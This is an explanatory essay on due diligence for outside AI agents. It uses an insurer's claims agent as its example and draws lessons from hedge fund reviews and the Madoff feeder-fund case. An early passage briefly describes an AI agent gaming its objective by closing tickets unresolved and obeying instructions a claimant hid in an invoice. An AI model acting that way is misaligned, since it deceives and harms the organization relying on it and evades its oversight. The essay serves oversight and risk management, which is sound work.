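# Due diligence on third-party AI models and agents

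## What an organization delegates when it uses outside AI

Due diligence on third-party AI is the work an organization does to find out whether it can rely on an AI system that another company built, hosts and can change. An insurer might use such a system to settle claims, or a city might use one to sort housing applications. The organization is still responsible for what the system does, even though it doesn't control the software. Buyers have long done similar checks before acquiring a company or giving money to a fund manager. The practice is newer for AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from economics and auditing.

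### Delegation

In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent, who makes some of the decisions on the principal's behalf. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account of this relationship in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it for AI. Delegation has costs whenever the two parties have different interests or know different things. The principal spends money on watching the agent, and the agent spends money on reassuring the principal, which economists call bonding. Some loss remains even then, because the agent still decides some things differently from how the principal would have.

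*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article that applies this theory to AI, describes two points at which the principal lacks information. Before hiring, a job candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does. After hiring, the employer may struggle to tell whether the employee did the work well, because direct observation costs too much and performance measures can mislead. Judging the work is even harder when the principal could not have done the task itself. A buyer of an AI agent is in much the same position, especially if it plans to use the agent in a setting where nobody has tried it.

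Unlike an employee, the artificial agent described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has no interests of its own, so it does not shirk or try to expand its own power. It can still fail the principal in two ways. The principal cannot write down its whole objective, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also takes in material that the principal never sees, and may act on information that the principal would have rejected. A claims agent, for example, could pay doubtful claims because its instructions stress speed, or follow text that a claimant has hidden in a repair invoice.

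The point about interests applies only to the software. An organization that buys outside AI also delegates to the company that sells it, and that company has ordinary business interests. It may switch to a cheaper model to save money, or stay quiet about errors to keep a customer.

An employee also stays roughly the same person from month to month, whereas *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats an artificial agent as something that can change after delegation. In the paper's account, the principal (the party that delegates) knows the agent only through recorded traces of its activity, so it cannot act on anything the traces leave out.

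Sources partly disagree about how much a delegator transfers to an agent along with the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes authority, responsibility and accountability in the transfer. By contrast, under the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in June 2023, a bank that uses a third party keeps the same responsibility for safe and lawful operation as if it had done the work in-house.

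### The parts of an outside AI system

A base model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, that other companies adapt to particular jobs. The model provider is the company that trains the model or serves it to others. Providers usually serve models through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The customer's software sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back, without holding a copy of the model.

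An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text. It might update a customer record, send an email or pay a bill. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition and covers only systems that could choose their own tools, change things in their surroundings and make at least three tool calls by themselves. (A tool call is a request to another program, such as a search engine or a database.) The vendor, the company that sells the finished product, often contributes the layer around the model: the instructions, the connections to other software and the limits on what the agent may do.

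Most vendors build their products on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Insurers also reported relying heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models, in the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance and pensions authority. The survey covered 347 companies in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, although most were still testing it in proofs of concept.

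Many products combine several models, which may come from different companies. In these multi-model pipelines, models call, supervise or check other models, or route work to them. The German insurer Allianz divides work among agents in this way in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, the system has seven agents. One plans the work, another watches over data security, and others check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount, and an audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for a human employee, who decides on payment. It takes less than five minutes from filing to the human review.

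The summary the employee reads is written by an AI agent. Unless they open the underlying file, they are judging one agent's account of what the others did. Other claims never reach an employee. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance in 2025.

### An insurer and its claims agent

Suppose an insurer buys a claims-handling agent from a vendor instead of building one. A customer files a claim for a damaged kitchen, with photographs and a repair invoice. The agent reads the file and writes a request to determine whether the policy covers the damage, and for how much. It sends the request to a routing service, a company that passes requests to one of several model providers according to price or availability. The provider runs a base model on computers it rents from a cloud company. The answer travels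 back the same way, and the agent proposes a payment. A second model, which the vendor supplies as part of the product, checks the payment before the money goes out. The insurer's contract does not name the company that made this second model.

The insurer has exactly one contract in this chain.

| Party | Has a contract with | Can see | Cannot normally see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | Vendor | Claims, payments from its own account, records the vendor shares | The agent's requests, or which model answered them |
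| Vendor | Insurer, routing service | The agent's instructions, its requests and the answers | The inner workings of the base model, or changes the provider does not announce |
| Routing service | Vendor, model provider | Requests and answers in transit, and where each request went | Whether the payment was right |
| Model provider | Routing service, cloud company | The model, changes to it, and the requests it receives | The insurer's identity, unless a request reveals it, and what became of the answer |
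| Cloud company | Model provider | Use of its machines, and possibly more, depending on the set-up | The purpose of the work |

The routing service, the model provider and the cloud company are fourth parties to the insurer, suppliers further up the chain with which it has no contract. The insurer can still ask the vendor to secure rights against them, but this may not succeed. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* warns that a customer's audit rights often do not reach the providers of the underlying models. A vendor may promise that its own tool complies with the law but decline to promise the same for the model inside it. As a fallback, Loeb & Loeb suggests that the customer ask the vendor to commit to making good-faith efforts to enforce audit rights against its suppliers, or to passing on whatever reports those suppliers make available.

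The insurer may leave decisions about its customers' data to its vendor. OpenRouter, which runs a routing service, states that it does not store prompts or responses unless the customer opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The model providers behind it have their own terms. Some store nothing routinely after processing, some may keep material only to prevent abuse, and others keep it for a set period and may train on it. OpenRouter's users can exclude providers whose terms they dislike, but in the insurer's case the user is the vendor. A setting in the vendor's account may therefore determine who keeps the photographs of their homes that the insurer's customers have sent in.

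Vendors can lack information too. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to set up their own agents, as the joint work of the platform and the customer. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. So the insurer may be asking the vendor questions that the vendor cannot answer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) argues more generally that spreading development over several organizations blurs who is responsible and hinders end-to-end audits of a product.

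The insurer could not simply look up the chain, either. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents and extracted a network of about 9,700 organizations. They caution that public documents omit private deals, which probably include the agreement between a small vendor and its routing service. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a memorandum for company boards by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says that vendors often build in third-party AI without the customer's knowledge.

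### Diligence, attestation, testing and monitoring

Due diligence is the inquiry an organization makes before it relies on another party and for as long as it continues to do so. US bank regulators use the term only for the stage before a contract and call the later stage ongoing monitoring. The wider sense suits AI better. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb consider a single round of diligence insufficient because AI models often keep changing, and they point out that a vendor who adds AI to an existing service may not trigger a new review. The insurer would start by asking which base model the agent uses, who may replace it, and with how much notice.

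Attestation, testing and monitoring are ways of getting answers, and they differ in who does the looking and when.

An attestation is a formal statement, by a person, firm or device, that something meets stated criteria. The vendor might provide a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The insurer then knows what the auditor examined and concluded. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept such reports as one input, and suggest that a bank consider whether their scope and results are relevant to the activity. For example, a clean report on the vendor's password rules has little bearing on whether the agent reads invoices correctly.

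Testing lets the organization observe the system directly, under conditions it chooses. The insurer could run the agent on old claims that its best adjusters have already decided and compare the decisions. The test needs enough claims to catch rare errors. If the agent makes a serious error on one claim in a hundred, a test on 100 randomly chosen claims has about a 37% chance of finding no serious errors (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 claims, the chance is about 5%. The result describes the system as it was on the day of the test, and the vendor or the model provider may have changed it since.

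Monitoring means observing an AI system while it is in use. The insurer might track how often the agent pays in full, how often customers appeal and how often an adjuster reverses the decision. Monitoring catches changes that an earlier test could not, but some of the harm will have happened by then.

In practice these overlap. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, typical monitoring includes reading reports on a third party's performance, visiting its people and testing the bank's own controls. A bank may also test the third party's controls directly in certain circumstances, depending on the risk. Much monitoring is therefore reading, often of material from the company the bank is monitoring. The insurer is in the same position if it follows its agent on a dashboard that the vendor runs. The insurer's own bank records, however, are independent evidence, because they neither come from the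 vendor nor pass through it. They show what the insurer paid, but not whether it should have paid it.

Statements are also easier to find than test results. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, while 23 had no public information about third-party testing. The index leaves out agents built for a single field, such as insurance claims, and would not include private test results, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the insurer would find.

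Sometimes the information is unavailable. The regulators advise banks to write down what they could not learn and work out what risk that leaves. The banks can then look for other evidence, add their own controls or choose another supplier.

### Why investors' experience may help

Investors have faced a similar arrangement for decades. A feeder fund collects money from investors and passes it to another manager, who invests it. Investors sign with the feeder fund and get statements from it, but may have no contract with the manager and no view of the manager's accounts. They use the feeder fund partly in the hope that somebody competent has chosen the manager and is monitoring them. Several such funds passed their clients' money to Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was exposed as a fraud in December 2008. Like the insurer, those clients relied on an agent they could not observe, and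 they had to trust the funds' judgment of him.

The comparison with investing in a fund has limits. A fund's investor may see little more than a reported balance until they ask for their money back, while the insurer sees every payment leave its account. The insurer can also run the same claim through the agent fifty times, whereas nobody can rerun a fund manager's year. But Madoff knew he was lying. An AI system can fail without anyone in the chain lying or even noticing, so checks that work by catching a liar may find nothing. Which lessons that investors drew from delegating to managers they could not observe also apply to AI, and which depend on facts about money and fraud that have no counterpart in software?

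## Operational due diligence in investing

Before giving money to a fund manager, a careful investor carries out two kinds of due diligence. Investment due diligence covers the strategy's likely returns, its risks and whether it suits the investor. Operational due diligence covers how the manager runs the firm, such as who holds the investments, who values them and who can move cash. The Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI) makes the same distinction, and adds that operational checks became much more formal in the fifteen years after Madoff's fraud.

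A fund manager can do well on investment due diligence and badly on operational due diligence, or the reverse. A gifted trader may be the only person keeping the fund's accounts, and a well-run firm may pick poor investments. An insurer does something like investment due diligence when it runs an AI claims agent on old claims and counts the errors. It needs operational due diligence to find out who can replace the agent's base model or release a payment.

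Operational reviews are now routine. The advisory firm Cambridge Associates carries out 200 to 300 a year on managers of private investment funds, using a questionnaire that covers topics from valuation to cybersecurity, according to its *2025 Private Investment Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026). Investors have also begun to ask about managers' own AI tools, according to *Boston Manager Research and ODD Roundtable 2026* (2026), notes from DiligenceVault, which sells diligence software.

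### How funds fail

The consultancy Capco made an influential case for these reviews in 2003. Its partners Christopher Kundro and Stuart Feffer studied 100 hedge funds (lightly regulated funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people) that had failed over twenty years. Hedgeweek's *Study shows operational risk is key factor in hedge fund failures* reported that they attributed 50% of the failures to operational problems alone and 38% to investment risk alone. In 85% of the operational failures, someone had misled investors, stolen money or traded without authority.

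These figures are weaker evidence than their popularity suggests. Capco used a private database, called its findings initial, and had consulting services to sell. The headline number also varies between and within sources. Anderson's *Hedge funds still risking operational failures* gives both 54% and 50%, while *Buyer be wary* gives 56%. Kundro and Feffer counted only funds that had to stop operating for reasons outside the managers' control. That left out most closures, since about 700 hedge funds closed in 2002 alone. They also had no comparison group of surviving funds, so they could not show how much a given weakness raises the risk of failure.

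The split between the two causes is doubtful too. Kundro and Feffer describe managers who lost money on investments and then altered their valuations to gain time. The failure of such a fund could be attributed to either the losses or the false valuations. Differences in classifying these cases may be one reason why Christory, Daul and Giraud, economists at the EDHEC business school in Nice, blamed fraud or misrepresentation for more than three quarters of hedge fund defaults, while Capco's percentages imply about 43%.

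### The main checks

*Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) describes in detail what investigators look for, based on 444 reports on hedge funds that a commercial investigation firm, HedgeFundDueDiligence.com, wrote between 2003 and 2008.

Operational due diligence starts with custody because every other check depends on the investments existing. A custodian independent of the manager, usually a bank or broker, should hold the fund's investments. A manager who holds them directly can sell them for personal gain or report investments that the fund never bought. *Operational Due Diligence* (2012), a guide from the investment consultant Meketa, treats this as a risk typical of hedge funds.

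Investigators also ask whether the prices of a fund's investments come from outside the firm. Some assets trade so rarely that they have no market price, and a manager who estimates their value can inflate it. In 65% of the funds that Brown and colleagues studied, all prices came from outside. Hedgeweek reported that Capco found valuation problems to be a main or contributing cause of about 35% of hedge fund failures. One example was a group of funds, run by a firm called Lipper, that failed in 2002. Kundro and Feffer thought investors could have seen beforehand that few outsiders were checking the prices of the funds' hard-to-sell securities.

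An auditor gives an opinion on the fund's accounts. Investigators prefer one of the Big Four accounting firms, which have reputations to lose and screen new clients for risk, and 63% of the funds had one. But an auditor can be fooled. The manager of a fund called Manhattan allegedly sent false account statements to investors, the auditor and the administrator (the outside firm that keeps a fund's books) for more than three years, and neither firm noticed. Most auditors also would not discuss their audits with the investigators, and some would not even confirm that the fund was a client, whether or not the fund had given permission.

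Cash controls determine who can send money out of the fund's accounts. Requiring two signatures makes theft harder, though Brown and colleagues point out that the second adds little if the signatories are not independent of each other. The investigation firm's standard required one person inside the fund and one independent outsider to sign for every transfer. Only 25% of the funds met it. Some funds also restricted where the money could go, for example by allowing their broker to pay only into the fund's own bank account.

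Background checks catch managers who hide past trouble. In this case, managers signed a form with yes-or-no questions about lawsuits and regulatory problems, and investigators compared the answers with outside records.

The investigators also asked administrators directly about a fund's assets and performance instead of relying on the manager's figures. One manager had told them that the fund held over $300 million more than it did. In October 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted Madoff as saying that a third-party check is "an absolute must" when investigating a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

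### Segregation of duties and the right of veto

Most of these checks apply segregation of duties, the principle that nobody who can take an asset should also control the records that would reveal the loss. A manager who picks the investments, holds them, values them and writes the statements can hide a theft for years. If the custodian and administrator are separate, the manager has to recruit or deceive them to hide it. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019), commenting on a risk alert from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told managers without an independent administrator to expect closer scrutiny from investors.

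Kundro and Feffer argued that investors may be unable to predict which managers will cheat, but can find out which ones have the opportunity. This reasoning also applies well to AI. An insurer can limit what its claims agent can do without knowing why it might go wrong. A payment limit works the same way whether the agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice or misreads the invoice.

Investors can divide duties inside their own organizations too. The people who want to invest in a fund are badly placed to judge whether it is safe, especially after months of courting the manager. Some investors have one team judge both the fund's appeal and its safety, while others give an independent operational team a veto. In a 2013 Deutsche Bank survey, reported in Thind's *Operational due diligence*, nearly 70% of operational teams had an explicit veto, and they used it in almost 10% of reviews.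 At the survey average of 50 reviews a year, that would be about five vetoes. 63% of investors said they would not reconsider a fund after a veto.

The reviewers can veto an investment without proving wrongdoing. Chris Goodeve-Ballard, whose team has an absolute veto, said it immediately vetoed a fund that would let reviewers approach its directors only in writing, through lawyers. According to DiligenceVault's *NYC Roundtable Takeaways*, investors now widely treat a manager's refusal to share the SEC's letter of examination findings as a red flag and a possible reason for a veto. If an insurer's claims department wants to buy an AI agent, someone outside that department needs a similar power to refuse.

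### What the investigators found in 444 reports

The funds in *Trust and Delegation* belonged to 403 advisers. A typical report was 100 to 200 pages long. It cost the client $12,500 and took four to eight weeks, according to a revised draft by Brown and colleagues from November 2009. Most of the clients were funds of hedge funds, which invest other people's money in several hedge funds.

The investigators often caught managers saying things that did not match the evidence:

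| What the investigators found | Share of funds |
| --- | --- |
| Any misrepresentation or inconsistency | 42% |
| Misrepresentation of past legal or regulatory problems, or of the manager's background | 21% |
| The manager said something that written documents contradicted | 21% |
| The fund and its administrator described cash controls differently | 16% |
| The fund or its administrator refused to answer a question | 14% |
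| Figures for the fund's assets disagreed between sources | 10% |
| The investigators could not verify performance | 9% |
| The investigators could not verify assets | 8% |

The 42% includes both deliberate lies and honest mistakes, from concealing a lawsuit to misremembering the fund's signature rules. A narrower and more telling figure is the 15% of managers who left out some or all of their past legal or regulatory problems, although they knew the client had hired the firm to check. Brown and colleagues called these managers "liars" and "strategic liars" in their June 2009 draft, and softened this to "misstatements" in November. About 10% of all the funds disclosed no problems but had one that a background check found, which an investor relying on the managers' questionnaires would have missed.

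The lack of a Big Four auditor was the only warning sign Brown and colleagues found that could have helped an investor spot such managers more cheaply. In their November draft, they overstate this finding by calling a relationship with a major auditor a "sufficient statistic" for the tendency to tell the truth, which would mean that an investor who knew the auditor would learn nothing more about honesty from the other checks. In the June draft, the link was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

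In the paper's June draft, managers who had disclosed only some of their problems later reported higher risk-adjusted returns than other managers. Brown and colleagues suspected that people who misled the investigators might also have made their returns look better than they were. By November they had replaced the separate measures of honesty with a single score for operational risk, and worse scores were associated with poorer later performance. The version they published in 2012 in the *Journal of Financial Economics* keeps that conclusion. They write in the abstract that "many funds suffer from operational problems" but give no percentages there, so the percentages in the table are best attributed to the 2009 drafts.

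None of those shares applies to hedge funds in general, because the firm investigated a fund only when a client asked and paid for it. Clients favored larger funds with higher past returns, and were more likely to order a report when a fund had no Big Four auditor. About 41% of the investigated funds had a past legal or regulatory problem, compared with 16% of funds in managers' 2006 SEC filings. The difference probably arose both because clients picked riskier funds and because managers told the SEC less than the investigators found.

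To deal with this, Brown and colleagues used economist James Heckman's two-stage method. They first estimated how likely each of about 9,000 funds was to attract a report, given its size, returns, fees and other features. They then included a term based on that estimate in their later analyses, to separate the effects of weak controls from the effects of being the kind of fund that clients investigate. The method depends on the first estimate being roughly right, and it does not adjust the raw percentages.

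On average, a report came out about three months after the fund's performance had peaked, when money was flowing in fastest. Because each report took weeks to write, clients were ordering them at almost exactly the peak. Exceptional returns tend to fall back toward the average, so many clients were considering a fund just as its best period ended, and when they least wanted to hear bad news about it. An insurer that reviews an AI vendor straight after an impressive demonstration is in a similar position.

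### A single score for operational risk

Investors would like a quick way to decide which of thousands of funds to examine closely, since each report costs $12,500. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds*, proposed the ω-score (omega-score). They started with the SEC filings, which covered 2,299 of the funds in a commercial database, and called a fund a "problem" fund if its management company reported past legal or regulatory trouble. Conflicts of interest were much more common among problem funds. For example, 50% had a related investment company, compared with 16% of the others. A court struck down the filing requirement in June 2006, so Brown and colleagues designed the score to approximate this pattern using facts that investors could still get, such as a fund's returns, size, age and fees.

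*Trust and Delegation* instead builds the score from the due diligence reports, using canonical correlation. This method takes the facts in the reports about a fund's controls (*X*) and the facts about the fund in commercial databases (*Y*), and finds weights *a* and *b* that make the weighted sums *a·X* and *b·Y* correlate as strongly as possible. The ω-score is *a·X*. The strongest correlation was 0.48, so the two sums share about 23% of their variation (0.48 squared). A Big Four auditor lowers the score far more than anything else, at −0.90. Pricing by outsiders also lowers it, at −0.39, while in-house accounting raises it, at 0.42.

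A higher score strongly predicted poorer performance after the report, but its link with fund failure was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Brown and colleagues had also made the score more likely to predict failure by choosing facts for *Y* that earlier research had already tied to it.

Another weakness of the 2008 version, which they acknowledge, is that it uses legal trouble as a proxy for operational risk. Some lawsuits have nothing to do with operations, and some badly run funds, including undiscovered frauds, would count as safe because they haven't yet attracted a regulator's attention.

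"Failure" is also a rough measure, because a fund in the June draft counted as dead once it stopped reporting to a database. Funds died at four or more times the normal rate when the investigators both had trouble verifying their assets or performance and caught a misrepresentation. But funds with the best cash controls also died more often, presumably because some large, successful funds stopped reporting once they no longer needed the publicity.

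Still, the score captured risk that ordinary measures would miss. In the published version of *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds*, operational risk explained failure better than financial risk did. In the due diligence data, funds with steadier returns were more likely to fail, and Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that some managers were smoothing their figures. If an AI agent's reported accuracy never varies, it might deserve the same suspicion.

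### Whether diligence changed where the money went

The June 2009 draft offers some evidence that investors acted on what the investigators found. Among 197 investigated funds, those that had disclosed all their past problems took in more money over the following year, and those whose managers had got facts wrong in interviews took in less. However, the link between disclosure and inflows was barely significant, and it disappeared when Brown and colleagues added other funds run by the same managers. They also note that successful managers have less to hide, so investors may have been rewarding success rather than disclosure.

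The rest of Brown and colleagues' evidence suggests the opposite. When they tested the ω-score in November, it had no influence on where investors put their money. Investors followed past returns, however risky the fund's operations. The investigated funds took in more than twice as much money, relative to their size, as similar uninvestigated funds. Among the investigated funds, those with past legal or regulatory problems took in more than those without.

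This doesn't prove that clients ignored the reports. Each report initially went to one client, while the inflow figures combine all investors' money. A client could have read about a fund's weak controls and decided not to invest while others did. It is also unsurprising that the investigated funds were popular, since someone had liked each of them enough to pay for a report.

The Deutsche Bank survey gives more direct evidence that reviews can stop an investment, because almost 10% of reviews ended in a veto and some funds therefore lost money they would otherwise have received. But the survey relies on investors' own accounts from 2013, after Madoff's fraud had frightened them, and the reports date from 2003 to 2008. Investors also don't always analyze the information they collect. HedgeNordic's *Quantifying the Value of Operational Due Diligence (ODD)* (2023) summarizes a Goldman Sachs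 survey of 89 professionals, in which 46% had a system for collecting data from managers but only 36% analyzed what they had collected.

Diligence probably kept some investors out of bad funds but had little effect on the market as a whole. A vendor's list of famous customers should likewise give an insurer little reassurance, because those customers may never have reviewed the product, or may have bought it despite a worrying review.

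### Counterparts for AI

Most of the checks on funds have some counterpart for an insurer's claims agent, but custody and direct confirmation do not. A custodian protects securities because whoever holds them controls them, but a vendor can copy claim files while the insurer still holds them. Direct confirmation fails because the routing service and the model provider are fourth parties and have no obligation to answer the insurer.

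| Check on a fund | What it is meant to catch | Nearest counterpart for an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent custody | Theft, or investments that don't exist | None |
| Independent pricing | Inflated results | The insurer's own adjusters grade a sample of decisions |
| Capable auditor | False accounts | Partial: an outside report on the vendor's controls, such as a SOC 2 report, which does not show whether decisions are right |
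| Two-party control of cash | One person diverting money | An employee approves payments above a set amount; a second model from the same vendor is not independent |
| Background check | Hidden lawsuits and penalties | The same check on the vendor; none for a new model version, which has no past |
| Direct confirmation from third parties | Overstated or invented assets | None, unless the vendor arranges it |
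| Reviewer's veto | Enthusiasm for a deal overriding a warning | Someone outside the claims department can refuse the purchase |

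## How feeder funds failed to detect Madoff's fraud

Fairfield Sentry was the largest of the feeder funds that passed clients' money to Bernard Madoff. Walter Noel and Jeffrey Tucker started it in 1990, and their firm, Fairfield Greenwich, ran it until Madoff's arrest in December 2008. By then the fund had placed over 95% of its $7.2 billion with him, according to Massachusetts regulators. Nobody confirmed with a source outside Madoff's firm that the shares on his statements existed, even though the fund had an outside custodian, a Big Four auditor and a consultant who read the statements every month. Having these in place would have been enough to pass several of the checks that operational reviewers make.

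Much of the detail comes from one side of a lawsuit. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee who recovers money for Madoff's customers, is suing the fund's managers. *Trustee's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Picard, 2026), his January 2026 brief, quotes emails and sworn testimony, but he chose them to support his case, and the claims taken from it below are allegations. The managers say that Madoff deceived them too.

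### Madoff's claimed strategy

Madoff told most clients that he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in large US companies from the S&P 100 index, then bought put options and sold call options against them. The puts would limit his losses by giving him the right to sell at a fixed price. The calls would give their buyers the right to buy at a fixed price, so he would give up any gains above that price in return for cash that helped pay for the puts.

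Suppose the shares cost $100, the put allows a sale at $95 and the call allows a purchase at $105. Leaving aside the price of the options, the loss is limited to $5 if the shares fall to $80, and the gain is limited to $5 if they rise to $120. When the market looked unfavorable, Madoff claimed to sell everything and hold US Treasury bills.

Other managers did use this strategy, but it doesn't produce steady gains by itself. If the price is between $95 and $105 when the options expire, neither pays anything, so the investor's gains and losses follow the market. *Trustee's Responses to Defendants' Statement of Material Facts* (Picard, 2026) makes the same point about volatility. Sentry nevertheless reported gains of roughly 10% a year with very few losing months. Madoff could have achieved that only by repeatedly guessing correctly when to enter and leave the market.

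Madoff never made the trades, as Picard and the managers agree. They also agree that software built at his firm produced hundreds of thousands of false statements and trade confirmations. Clients' deposits went into bank accounts that Madoff used to run a Ponzi scheme. At the end of 2007, the firm had about 4,900 customer accounts and claimed to manage about $74 billion.

Madoff could keep the fraud going because his firm chose the trades as investment adviser, carried them out as broker, and held the shares as custodian. With no segregation of duties, clients who compared a trade confirmation with a monthly statement were comparing two documents from the same firm.

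### The checks behind Fairfield Sentry

Suppose a family outside the United States put $1 million into Sentry in 2005. The fund had no employees of its own and sent nearly all its money to Madoff's firm. Its reports to the family were based on Madoff's figures. Five parties seemed to protect the family from fraud.

| Party | What the family might have believed | What the party did, according to Picard |
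| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairfield Greenwich, the fund's manager | It verified Madoff's trades and holdings | It relied on Madoff's records and a disputed visit to his office |
| Gil Berman, a consultant | He checked every trade and price | He summarized Madoff's monthly statements |
| Citco, the custodian and administrator | It held the fund's shares | It copied Madoff's records into its own |
| PwC, the fund's auditor | It audited the investments | It audited the fund's financial statements, but not Madoff's trades |
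| Friehling & Horowitz, Madoff's auditor | A capable firm audited Madoff | It was a two-person firm unqualified for the work |

Berman was a retired options trader who had once worked with Tucker. Tucker hired him in 1995 and told him to "please just report the activity" and leave out any "editorial commentary". Berman worked only from Madoff's monthly statements. The daily trading records usually reached him weeks or months after he had delivered his summary, and Fairfield never gave him the guidelines that Madoff was supposed to follow. In 2003 Fairfield told one investor, Banco Atlantico, that Berman independently verified all the fund's trading and pricing, but Berman testified that he never did anything to check prices.

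Even so, in June 2008 he warned Amit Vijayvergiya, Fairfield's chief risk officer, that some of May's options trades didn't fit the strategy and had produced excess profits. This was six months before Madoff's firm collapsed. He urged Fairfield to get same-day confirmation of options trades and find out who was on the other side of them. He also recommended an audit of the assets, recorded in the notes of their conversation with the question "are all funds there?" Picard alleges that Fairfield did none of this and hid the warning.

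Berman found the problem in records that Madoff had invented. A reviewer who sees only a supplier's own records can therefore still find contradictions in them, though in this case that took thirteen years, and a more careful forger might have left none.

Citco's staff had doubts much earlier. According to Picard, by 2000 they wanted reassurance from Madoff's auditor that the assets existed, but never got it. Ger-Jan Meijer, of Citco's internal audit department, spent years asking colleagues whether the assets were real and whether the auditor was up to the job. Citco tried to carry out checks at Madoff's office in 2002 and reported internally that the mission had "failed". Tucker had told Citco not to upset Madoff.

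In 2006 Citco asked to give up its role as custodian. Fairfield needed it to stay because Sentry's listing on the Irish Stock Exchange, which helped with marketing, required a custodian separate from the investment adviser. Citco stayed in return for a large fee increase and a revised offering document that described its role more accurately. From then on, an attentive investor could have learned that Citco did not hold the shares. In 2008 Citco spent ten months trying to arrange another review of Madoff, and Picard alleges that Fairfield ignored its messages.

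PwC audited only Sentry's financial statements, a narrower job than investors might have assumed from its name. Most of what it knew about Madoff came through Dan Lipton, Fairfield's chief financial officer. Lipton told PwC that Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, was a "boutique firm specializing in broker dealers", but Fairfield had known since at least 2005 that the firm had one employee and annual sales of only $180,000. David Friehling, the firm's working accountant, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2009 and admitted that he had not independently verified Madoff's figures.

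These parties also relied on each other's assurances. In April 2000 Tucker told PwC that Berman checked the consistency of trading prices, which might have given its auditors some comfort about Madoff's figures. Fairfield cited PwC and Citco to reassure investors. All of these assurances were ultimately based on a single source, Madoff's own records. An insurer could be in the same position with its AI claims agent if a consultant reviews the vendor's logs, an auditor reads the consultant's report, and nobody compares the logs with the claims.

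### What Fairfield said it had verified

In May 2001 the trade publication *MAR/Hedge* and the financial weekly *Barron's* both questioned Madoff's returns. Tucker says he then visited Madoff's office, where Madoff showed him paper records and a computer screen from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central ownership records for most US shares. The screen appeared to confirm that Sentry owned one of the stocks in its portfolio.

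Picard thinks the visit probably never happened, because neither the building's entry records nor Madoff's calendar mentions it and Madoff seems to have spent most of that month in Europe. Even by Tucker's own account, the check was weak. He had never seen a DTC screen, so he couldn't tell a real one from a fake. Madoff chose what Tucker saw, and Tucker brought no documents to compare it with and took no printout. Fairfield nevertheless used the visit in its marketing for years and, according to Picard, told investors that it made such checks regularly.

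Fairfield's claims about options were even weaker. Madoff said he bought his options from large financial institutions instead of on an exchange. If one of these counterparties failed, it might not pay what it owed on the puts, leaving Sentry without its protection against losses. In a 2005 practice session for sales staff, Vijayvergiya said that Madoff spread the trades among 8 to 12 well-capitalized counterparties. He also told two investors that Merrill Lynch and Deutsche Bank were among them. Within the firm, Fairfield had acknowledged that it could not verify who the counterparties were. Tucker admitted to Massachusetts regulators in 2009 that he had never known their identities.

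If Fairfield had known the names of the banks, it could have asked them whether the trades existed. Not knowing the names was more serious than a gap in its credit analysis, because it left Fairfield without an outside party who could confirm that Madoff was trading at all.

### The managers' defense and the state of the case

The managers say Madoff fooled them as he fooled everyone else. They point to his standing in the industry and to the effort his staff put into forgery, which they say included a program that imitated DTC screens. Picard accepts that the staff forged DTC reports on paper, using a high-speed laser printer bought for the purpose, but disputes that the firm could fake a live screen. The managers' expert, Cameron Funkhouser, a former investigator for FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, also argues that they would not have invested their own money in a scheme they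 knew to be a fraud.

Funkhouser's point is somewhat persuasive. Vijayvergiya tried to withdraw much of his own investment in Sentry in December 2008. Picard takes this as evidence of guilty knowledge, but it also shows that Vijayvergiya still had a substantial sum in the fund just before it collapsed.

The managers can also say that the SEC investigated Madoff in 2005 and 2006 and missed the fraud. Picard replies that Fairfield helped to mislead the investigators. Before Vijayvergiya and a colleague spoke to the SEC, Madoff coached them by telephone, beginning with "Obviously this call never took place." But the SEC's inspector general concluded in 2009 that its staff had received detailed complaints about Madoff and had never verified his trades with an independent third party.

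Massachusetts brought its own case in April 2009, when Secretary of the Commonwealth William Galvin accused Fairfield of misleading investors about how thoroughly it had checked Madoff. Fairfield settled that September without admitting or denying the accusations, agreeing to repay the state's investors about $8 million and pay a $500,000 fine.

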